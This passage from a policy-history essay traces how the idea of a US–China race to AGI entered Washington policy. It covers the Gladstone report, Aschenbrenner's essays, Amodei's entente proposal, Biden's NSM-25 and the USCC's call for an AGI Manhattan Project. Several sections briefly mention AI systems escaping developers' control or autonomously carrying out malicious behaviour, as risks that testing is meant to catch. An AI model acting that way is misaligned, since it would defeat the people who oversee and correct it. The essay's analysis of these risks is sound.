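Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their beliefs about future risks from AI. Even if both answers are true, they don't settle Stretton's objection. A fellow given no instructions might still hesitate to recommend something that would upset the fellowship's funders, and a programme about emerging technology will tend to attract people who already think AI is important.

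Fortune's summary also says Open Philanthropy was using its influence "covertly", which seems too strong. The footnotes to Cruz's letter cite Horizon's own web page about its fellows and Open Philanthropy's pages about its grants. Anyone could find out who the fellows were, though people who dealt with one in a Senate office might not have known to look.

The fellows' placements are evidence of access. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages readers to donate, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. This shows that Horizon is good at starting careers, which may matter a great deal over ten years. Showing influence by the end of 2024 would require identifying a bill or rule that a fellow changed, but the published accusations are about who paid the fellows and where they worked. If the fellows did push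 Congress in the direction Politico described, they pushed it towards worrying about catastrophe, and that worry could later support either regulation or a race.

Open Philanthropy's money also reached newer groups. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described several that appeared in 2023, some of which wanted limits on advanced models or tougher chip restrictions on China. One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, got its funding through Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had a $2.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy for AI governance work. The founder of another, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it himself.

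### The Gladstone report

The State Department paid for the most drastic of these documents. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, had been briefing officials on AI risk since 2021. Its founders say that most officials agreed the risks were significant but told them another office was responsible. The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, eventually took an interest and asked for bids in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It awarded the contract to Gladstone. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that the contract was worth $250,000 when the results appeared on 11 March 2024.

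*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) defines AGI as a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, including long-term planning. Harris, Harris and Beall feared that people would use such systems as weapons, or that developers would lose control of them. The race they mainly worried about was between American companies, which had strong reasons to build quickly and weak ones to spend money on safety. They also warned that countries might compete to build their own systems, which could set off "an AGI arms race" and make war or a mass-casualty accident more likely.

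Under their plan, the government would first impose temporary safeguards, including export controls on chips, to gain time to build up its own expertise and prepare regulation. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced AI, and treaties would extend the system abroad. TIME reported that they also wanted to make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of compute, and to consider jail for people who published the inner workings of powerful models.

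To decide how strict the rules should be, Harris and colleagues proposed a measure called the AI breakout timeline: how long someone starting from scratch would need to match the best current system. The term comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Their example aimed for 18 months to match GPT-4. A rough calculation shows what that could mean, using the outside estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train:

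2 × 10^25 operations ÷ 4.7 × 10^7 seconds in 18 months ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations per second.

About a thousand H100 chips can sustain that rate, and they cost around $30 million at 2024 prices. A regulator would therefore have had to watch many companies and universities as well as the few large laboratories. The limit would also have had to fall as training methods improved, because the same chips could then train a model as capable as GPT-4 in less time.

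The government commissioned this report, as headlines said, but its first page states that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. The bureau wanted the study to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors, and the department did not answer TIME's questions about what it decided. Greg Allen, a policy analyst at CSIS, thought the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Mark Beall, one of the three authors, had by then left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group that hoped to get an AI safety law through Congress by the end of 2024. Congress did not enact the training limit or create the licensing agency that year.

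## 2024: the case for racing, as essayists and AI companies made it

Three months after the Gladstone report came out, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024). He started from a similar forecast of dangerous AGI and concluded that the United States had to build it first. His was the fullest argument for racing published that year. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made much shorter versions of it in July and October.

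Aschenbrenner came from the AI safety community. He had worked for a charity that funded AI governance research, and in 2023 he joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information, according to Fortune (2025). He said that he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a safety document, and that he was really fired for a memo that called the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied this.

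### Why holding back can look irrational

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, give the clearest statement of the reasoning for it. In *Against racing to AGI*, they identify four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends heavily on who that is, and that some other country is racing or will.

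They then describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs, partly because a race could be catastrophic for the winner too. But anyone who accepts these payoffs can want a race without being reckless or hostile to China.

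### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner bases his case that AGI is close on two trends, growth in training compute and improvement in algorithms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first long essay of the series, he estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 (2019). Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute, had the same effect as another 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. In his rough comparison, these gains took the models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 would take them to the level of an expert.

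He puts each trend at about half an order of magnitude a year. The gains multiply, as Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, so their orders of magnitude add up:

(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 years = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold.

But Aschenbrenner's best guess is five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six. Four would be smaller than the earlier jump he expects to see repeated, which he puts at 4.5 to 6. Given his estimate for algorithms, reaching five would require three orders of magnitude from compute, and so a cluster costing more than $100 billion by the end of 2027. He calls that plausible and thinks two orders of magnitude from compute are very likely.

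Most of the gap comes from counting four years between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the period is about 4.75 years. At the same rates, that gives 4.75 orders of magnitude, or about 56,000-fold, so the estimate holds despite the careless arithmetic.

Aschenbrenner next argues from compute to ability, for which the trends are weak evidence. He relies on what he calls unhobbling, which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words). He equates that to a few minutes of human thought, and several million tokens to months of work. A study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models worked the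 same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking would replace about three orders of magnitude of training compute.

Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner conceded some of this, since laboratories were running out of internet text to train on and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". But he was soon proved right about longer reasoning, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024.

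### From automated research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that can fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects hundreds of millions of copies to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He is therefore assuming that research speeds up about tenfold, from half an order of magnitude of progress a year to five orders of magnitude.

A tenfold speed-up is modest for a workforce that large. He imagines a core team of a few hundred human researchers, and a hundred million copies would outnumber them by several hundred thousand to one, so his forecast allows for steeply diminishing returns. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and adding copies doesn't add chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a tenfold speed-up could be too much to expect.

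Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead over Iraq.

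He also writes that "mere months" could be decisive, but the analogy doesn't support this. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight with equipment much older than their enemy's. The claim about months depends on a separate assumption, that the first superhuman systems could win almost immediately, for instance by hacking a rival's forces until they stopped working. He has no trend to extrapolate for this assumption, or for his view that the leader could even disable a nuclear arsenal by using better sensors to find submarines and mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers.

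### Theft, and what a lead is for

Aschenbrenner didn't think building faster was enough. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that American laboratories were practically handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought America's better algorithms might soon give it the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. China could erase that advantage by stealing the algorithms.

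He thought China could supply the rest itself. Huawei's AI chips seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If he was right about security, every American advance would also speed up China until the laboratories protected their work better. His argument for security is the most practical part of his case, because protecting the weights makes sense even to someone who doubts everything he says about 2027.

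He also argues, to people who fear the technology itself, that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. With a lead of two years rather than two months, the United States could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, instead of rushing through the most dangerous period. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who may build superintelligence. He calls a treaty before then "fanciful", because either side could break it and gain a decisive lead within months.

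Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it assumes that the leading country would give up part of its lead to pause. A government that believes a lead of a few months can decide a war has a strong reason not to give up six months, and it may not know how far behind its rival is. The argument requires short leads to be decisive, which makes the race urgent, but it also requires the leading country to feel safe enough to pause. Both can hold only if the lead is long and the government knows it. Aschenbrenner also admits that countries that expect to lose would have "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

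### The trillion-dollar cluster and The Project

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extended the compute trend to 2030. The largest training cluster would need about one gigawatt of power in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, when it would cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of US electricity production. He wanted the clusters in America or close allied democracies, not in the Gulf monarchies that were bidding for them. He thought American natural gas could power them if the government relaxed environmental reviews and permitting rules.

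He argues in *The Project* that companies could not be left in charge of the result. By 2027 or 2028 he expects "some form of government AGI project", probably a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the state, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would join. Besides China, his reasons include the danger that superintelligence would let a chief executive overthrow the government. He thinks elected officials should control it for the same reason they control nuclear weapons.

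He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he titles one part "Why The Project is the only way" and says that starting earlier would be better, so officials could reasonably read the claim as advice.

| Step | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows tenfold every two years | Measured trend | On schedule |
| Algorithms improve at the same rate | Measured trend, with wide error bars | Hard to check, since laboratories keep their methods secret |
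| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Assumption about what compute buys | Close: AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of the research, but people still direct it |
| Automated research fits a decade's progress into a year | Assumption | Not yet reached |
| A short lead brings military dominance | Assumption | Untested |
| China makes an all-out effort to build AGI | Assumption | Doubtful |
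| The largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 | Trend, if investors keep paying | The one-gigawatt stage arrived roughly on time |
| The government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Assumption about politics | No such project, with up to two years left |

The compute forecast is the easiest to check. The largest training systems of 2026 perform about 10^21 operations a second, about 140 times the roughly 7 × 10^18 of the system that trained GPT-4. That increase is slightly more than the two orders of magnitude he predicted. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) identified a site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company as the world's first gigawatt data centre.

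His ten-gigawatt step has not happened yet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that ten gigawatts would support a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. That would be about 2,500 times GPT-4's training compute, so the later rows of his table are at least consistent with what the hardware could do.

His predictions were most accurate about the technology and, so far, least accurate about governments. A reader impressed by the technology trends may also trust his claims about war and China, which those trends do not support.

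### Amodei's entente

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* on his website in October 2024. Most of it is about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and uses it to mean systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought such systems might arrive as early as 2026.

In the part on peace and government, he proposes an "entente strategy" and credits the idea to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, expand its AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to build "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes this passage. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries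 would eventually be better off giving up the contest. Transformer summarises the offer as requiring authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies, which goes further than the quoted passage.

Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a secure supply chain would give America room to regulate its own companies. By late 2024 he wanted the lead in order to determine what kind of governments would dominate the world. He was more cautious than Aschenbrenner about how long the lead would last, and he didn't ask for a government project. He said that even a temporary advantage would be useful, and only hoped that democracies could turn it into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Of the four parts of the test, he named a threshold, rivals and a prize, and treated the fourth, a lasting lead, as a possibility.

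The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage American security, regardless of one's ethical views. He wrote that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". In 2026, Amodei himself called for slower development.

### Altman's two futures, and an earlier pitch

Altman made the argument for a general audience in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, and that there was "no third option". He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted international safety norms, and to keep talking to China about them. His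 proposals did not include the licensing agency he had proposed to senators fourteen months earlier.

Altman had apparently cited China to ask for government money years earlier. According to a New Yorker account relayed by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, but it was a plan to lead the industry by 2030 rather than a crash programme to build AGI.

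This account shows that the race was part of a funding request five years before ChatGPT made AGI a subject for Congress, when OpenAI was still a non-profit with nothing to sell. It is one official's judgement, reported years afterwards, and can't establish what Altman believed.

### What the writers stood to gain

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essays. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) already described him as its founder on 23 June. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Fortune reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The fund buys shares in chipmakers, power companies and data centre businesses, the industries that would receive the trillions he wanted America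 to spend. He ends the cluster essay by hinting that Nvidia's shares are still too cheap.

His friend Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, told Fortune that the fund was a way to earn credibility by betting on his own forecast. The fund's spokesperson said he had almost all his wealth in it. Both are good evidence that he believes AI will advance quickly, but weak evidence that he believes his argument about China, because the same shares would rise if American companies spent the money racing one another. Some former colleagues agreed with his predictions but objected to his stoking a race with China.

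Altman and Amodei had more direct interests. In February 2024 OpenAI's sales were running at about $2 billion a year, double the rate six months earlier, and Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion for chips and data centres. Public help with infrastructure would therefore have been worth a great deal to him. Anthropic needed to expand quickly to stay in business, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei had also asked Congress for mandatory testing, which would have applied to his own company.

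### Who read them in Washington

There is little evidence about who in government read *Situational Awareness*. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, but does not name any of them or identify a decision that it changed. Its best-known admirer, Ivanka Trump, praised it on social media but held no government position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that it has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report from Gladstone AI, cites the essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the USCC's recommendation together, which shows that people working on the idea saw a connection, but not that the commissioners had read Aschenbrenner.

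The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought when he first read the essay that some general would see it and demand action. By 2025 he was more worried that people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible would use it, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. They could easily quote him on beating China and leave out the six-month pause.

The evidence that the entente idea had influence in government is mainly Tegmark's remark that it was gaining support in national security circles, and he was writing to stop it. Amodei's essay appeared on 11 October 2024, less than two weeks before Biden signed NSM-25, which officials had been working on for most of a year. Any resemblance between the essay and the memorandum is more likely due to the RAND draft and the people around it than to the essay.

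## The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, after about a year of work by his staff. It was the government's first strategy for AI in national security. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War papers had inspired it, including NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that Biden proposed no comparable build-up for AI. But if his administration had privately come to believe in an AGI race, the memorandum was the obvious place to act on that belief.

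Most of the memorandum is public. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the evening before the memorandum came out, officials said that a classified annex mainly covers threats from adversaries.

### What the text contains

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains none of the terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence", "China" or "race". It also doesn't contain "extinction" or "existential", terms used in the warnings of 2023.

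| Term | Times used | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, general intelligence, superintelligence | 0 | |
| China, race | 0 | |
| General-purpose | 6 | Current AI and what it may become |
| Frontier | 11 | Mostly the best current models; five uses concern safety tests |
| Lead (as a noun) | 2 | An American lead to "retain" or "maintain" |
| Competitor(s) | 6 | Foreign rivals, never named |

Biden's memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance". That standard rises whenever a company releases a better system, so a country that reached it first would have to keep improving its systems to continue meeting it.

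Biden expected AI to keep improving. He wrote that the forces behind recent progress, such as better algorithms and growing investment, "show little sign of abating". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented on the text line by line in *Noteworthy* (2024). One of them, Caleb Withers, expected companies to train models with at least 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. That is slightly more than half an order of magnitude a year for about seven years, which is close to Aschenbrenner's rate. Withers concluded that the government should prepare for dramatic advances and welcomed a permanent safety-testing office, but he did not call for a race.

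In the passage closest to Bostrom's argument, Biden ordered the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden mentioned automated AI research only as a hazard, while Aschenbrenner saw it as the way the leading country would extend its lead.

### What Biden ordered

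Biden set three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to keep building international rules.

Under the first objective, Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal power to bring people with AI skills into the country quickly. He also asked his chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. According to CSIS, he asked only for coordination because Congress, the states and local governments held much of the relevant power. The instructions came with no new money.

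To guard against espionage, Biden ordered intelligence officials to review how well they were watching for threats to AI companies and chipmakers. The committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that makes a model much cheaper to copy, above all its weights. Four months earlier, Aschenbrenner had called for far tighter security. Biden offered the laboratories help but did not require them to meet a security standard.

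The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether the models could act autonomously or help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear risks. All the testing depended on companies agreeing to take part. When a reporter on the press call asked about making the companies' safety promises binding, an official said that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments.

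The second objective was to get AI into use. Biden wanted easier procurement and shared computing, so that agencies could buy from AI companies that had never held a defence contract. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought adoption mattered more than the lead itself. If the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but the Pentagon adopted AI 5 to 10 years late, he argued, the lead "doesn't amount to much". Even with a 24-month lead and a five-year delay, the Pentagon would have worse AI than a Chinese military that adopted Chinese models in less than three years.

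A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to suppress free speech unlawfully and from removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping jointly endorsed human control over that decision the following month, as Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The framework required safeguards for other risky uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard if it would seriously impede critical operations, but could not delegate this power and had to review every waiver annually.

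Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum, and most of its deadlines were 90 days or longer. Only a few tasks, such as setting up a procurement working group, fell due while he was president. Ben Buchanan, his special adviser on AI, who had worked on the document, later said that it gave agencies "a lot of top cover and direction", but that he and his colleagues "were all out by January". President Trump did not replace the memorandum until June 2026.

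### The four-part test

NSM-25 fits the AGI race framing only weakly and in part. It sets no threshold for countries to race toward. It does describe unnamed competitors who were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more than American companies could match without government support. Biden also described rewards for leading, such as economic growth and avoiding strategic surprise, but these go to whichever country is ahead at the time, and he promised no special prize for reaching a particular point first.

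Biden wrote that the United States could not take its AI industry for granted, and he did not suggest that its lead would last. Most of his orders were meant to keep a lead that others could end. An advantage that takes this much work to maintain is very different from the decisive one Bostrom described. The classified annex might name China, but that would not change the public orders.

On the scale of adoption, the memorandum is an executive directive. In it, Biden adopted the idea that leadership in frontier AI matters for national security.

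### What officials said the same day

Officials named China more readily in their spoken remarks than in the memorandum. On the press call, one warned of "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". Jake Sullivan presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, which the White House published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He accused China of using AI to repress its people, said American companies were going "head-to-head" with Huawei, and promised to "win the competition for the 21st century".

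Sullivan didn't mention AGI. He told the officers that experts disagreed widely about what would come next. Some expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially, "building on themselves" well within the decade. Others thought progress would soon level off, and that applying existing systems would matter most. He said his job was to prepare for the whole range.

Much of the memorandum consists of measures that are worthwhile whether AI progress is fast or slow, such as recruiting engineers, protecting model weights and teaching the armed forces to use AI. A crash programme to build AGI makes sense only if progress is fast.

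Sullivan said the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power in the next few years. CSIS compared this with a total American generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts and concluded that AI might take as much as 25 percent of the country's electricity. The share would probably be higher at the upper end of Sullivan's range, because power plants don't all run all the time. Adding hundreds of gigawatts is hard to justify unless one expects AI to grow roughly as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted. Biden put no such figure in the memorandum, though he signed a separate order on data centres in January 2025.

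Sullivan also previewed new rules on which countries could buy advanced chips and said he wanted America to be the world's "technology partner of choice", a goal closer to competing for market share than to racing to build AGI.

Lael Brainard, who ran the National Economic Council, said in a White House statement that keeping the lead in "the most advanced AI models" would be vital for security in the coming years. Her reasons were mostly about industrial policy. She cited technologies that Americans had invented and then lost to other countries for lack of public support, and promised low household electricity bills and work for pipefitters.

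### A race document or a safety document

Readers disagreed about the memorandum. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, wrote that the administration took seriously the threat of losing "the global AI race". *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, an essay on the website of CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, urged Trump to build on Biden's work to stay ahead of China. CSIS judged that most of the memorandum was about outcompeting China.

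Others emphasised safety. In *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the memorandum as a strategy for using AI while "prioritizing its safety, security, and trustworthiness", and linked it to the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. An official on the press call described the memorandum as "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". Officials said they were trying to "thread the needle" between countering adversaries and protecting civil rights, according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024).

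CSIS's claim about "most" of the memorandum is hard to defend by page count. In the official 21-page version, about nine pages cover safety testing, safeguards and international norms, while six or seven cover talent, compute, espionage and procurement. The opening pages support CSIS better, since Biden began with wartime inventions and the danger of losing ground.

Sullivan denied that safety rules conflicted with fast adoption. He argued that they would speed it up, because people are slow to use systems they distrust, and gave the example of early railways, whose trains could run faster once there were safety standards. CSIS added that civil servants who don't know which uses are illegal tend to be cautious about all of them.

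This argument is convincing for agencies that use AI but less so for companies that build it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability shortly before release may have to choose between fixing it and staying ahead, the choice that worried Bostrom in 2017. Biden left that choice to the developer, because the tests were voluntary and he gave no one the power to stop a release. The memorandum therefore promoted safety mainly through what it required of the government.

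### What officials said in private and afterwards

The strongest evidence that officials thought in terms of a race comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published two days before Biden left office. It reported that Biden's senior staff were "unusually blunt" in background conversations. According to the column, every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch", and the staff "basically said" that nothing else mattered.

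Those last words show that the writers were paraphrasing people they did not name, and the paraphrase concerns AI in general, not AGI. The writers also presented stark choices of their own. In June 2025 Axios wrote that America would either keep its early advantages or face a possible world "dominated by communist China". Yet in the January column they predicted that the race would not have one winner, because other countries would soon copy or steal any big advance.

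Sullivan spoke to the same writers on the record, mostly about AI's dangers, and his concerns went beyond beating China. He feared that failure could spread "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" and put people out of work. He said he was "not an AI doomer", and he wanted Trump to seek a global framework with Xi. He also thought the government might need a new relationship with AI companies, perhaps "something more ambitious" than regulation and support, but he didn't say what. When a reporter had asked him a few days earlier to name the greatest threat to the country, he called China and Russia the easy answers and chose the speed and scale of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

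Buchanan, who worked on NSM-25, was more explicit about AGI. In March 2025 he appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, quotes him as defining AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". Buchanan expected AGI to bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" and thought America had to keep leading. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that he considered transformative AI likely before the end of the decade.

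Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, complained that Klein and Buchanan never explained why a short lead would matter. A six-month lead might produce an unbeatable weapon or only a small rise in national income. Marcus's doubts about the pace of AI have held up poorly, but he was right to ask what a short lead would achieve.

Buchanan came closer to answering it in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and adopting them for national security. He said a country could win the first part and still fall behind, as Britain and France did after inventing the tank. A lead in compute "buys us time", he said, but a country that wasted the time would get "zero points". He "would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence",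 but he would never advise giving up preeminence in AI either. He was speaking after a year out of office and disclosed that he advised Anthropic and other AI companies. Still, his remarks suggest he did not believe that the first to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

### Whether belief in AGI explains the text

Ordinary concern for technological leadership explains the orders on visas, permits and procurement. Schmidt's commission had asked for similar measures in 2021 without basing its case on AGI. The rivalry with China was older still. In *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan told The Wire China that Biden's chip controls extended an approach the first Trump administration had pioneered.

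The memorandum ordered tests of whether models could build other dangerous models, and it concentrated heavily on frontier AI. Officials who regarded AI as one more important industry would probably not have made those choices, which make more sense if the drafters thought AI might become extremely powerful within a few years. But people in the AI safety community had asked for such tests because they feared the technology, so the orders are poor evidence of a wish to race.

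Some allies had felt that the military reasons officials gave for the 2022 chip restrictions did not fully explain such a large change. In CSIS's view, NSM-25 supplied the rest of the explanation, which was the strategic importance of frontier AI. Buchanan maintains that the restrictions made sense without any assumption about AGI. These views are compatible, because a government can value the best models highly without expecting any of them to end the competition.

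The drafters may also have believed more than they wrote. They were writing for allies and rivals as well as their own agencies, and declaring a race to AGI would have alarmed many of those readers. The lack of such a declaration is therefore weak evidence of what Sullivan or Buchanan privately expected. Biden's orders are better evidence about policy. He did not start a government AGI project, set a date for reaching any capability, or make the laboratories protect their model weights, which were the steps Aschenbrenner thought a race required.

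## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project, and what China was doing

In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the USCC asked Congress for a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. President Biden had signed NSM-25 twenty-six days earlier without including such a project.

### What the commission asked for

The recommendation takes up about 150 words of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners asked Congress for two things but specified no agency, budget, deadline or safety requirement.

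One was "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it harder for a company to commit to a building that will take years to finish and pay for itself. A multiyear contract would let the government promise to keep buying for long enough to justify the investment.

The other was a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used a year earlier to make companies report on large models. American suppliers must generally accept rated orders and fill them before unrated ones. DX orders also take priority over those with the lower rating, DO. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes, such as nuclear missile submarines.

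The commissioners wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean chips, servers, transformers or gas turbines. The rating might have made a power company wait longer for a transformer, or an AI laboratory outside the project wait longer for chips. It would not have produced more chips, at least at first, because the best ones come from factories in Taiwan that American priority orders don't bind.

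### How the commission adopts its advice

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, around the time it was debating permanent normal trade relations with China. Party leaders in both chambers appoint its twelve members. In *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken says the commission usually holds six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, and then issues a report with recommendations.

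According to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024), the commissioners approved the 2024 report unanimously and voted to mark ten of its 32 recommendations as particularly important. The AGI programme was one of the ten. The report was nearly 800 pages long, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that all twelve members had strong views about AGI.

The Washington Times (2024) and other outlets called the programme the commission's top recommendation. It is listed first, but the commission numbers its recommendations in chapter order, and the first chapter with any was about technology. The newspaper also wrote that the aim was AI surpassing anything China had created, a comparison that isn't in the recommendation.

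### The commissioners' reasons

Kuiken says in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he proposed the idea to his colleagues. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who had wanted Senate committees to study AGI before choosing a policy, a step the commission skipped.

Kuiken argued that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies and left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made the bomb's plutonium. But the government owned those plants, chose the goal and kept the results secret. Kuiken didn't tell Axios whether it should do the same with AGI.

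When Axios asked him about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". This addressed who should control AGI, but not whether anyone could. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, but didn't suggest how. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was asked whether a race called for more regulation. He said the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to it, and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

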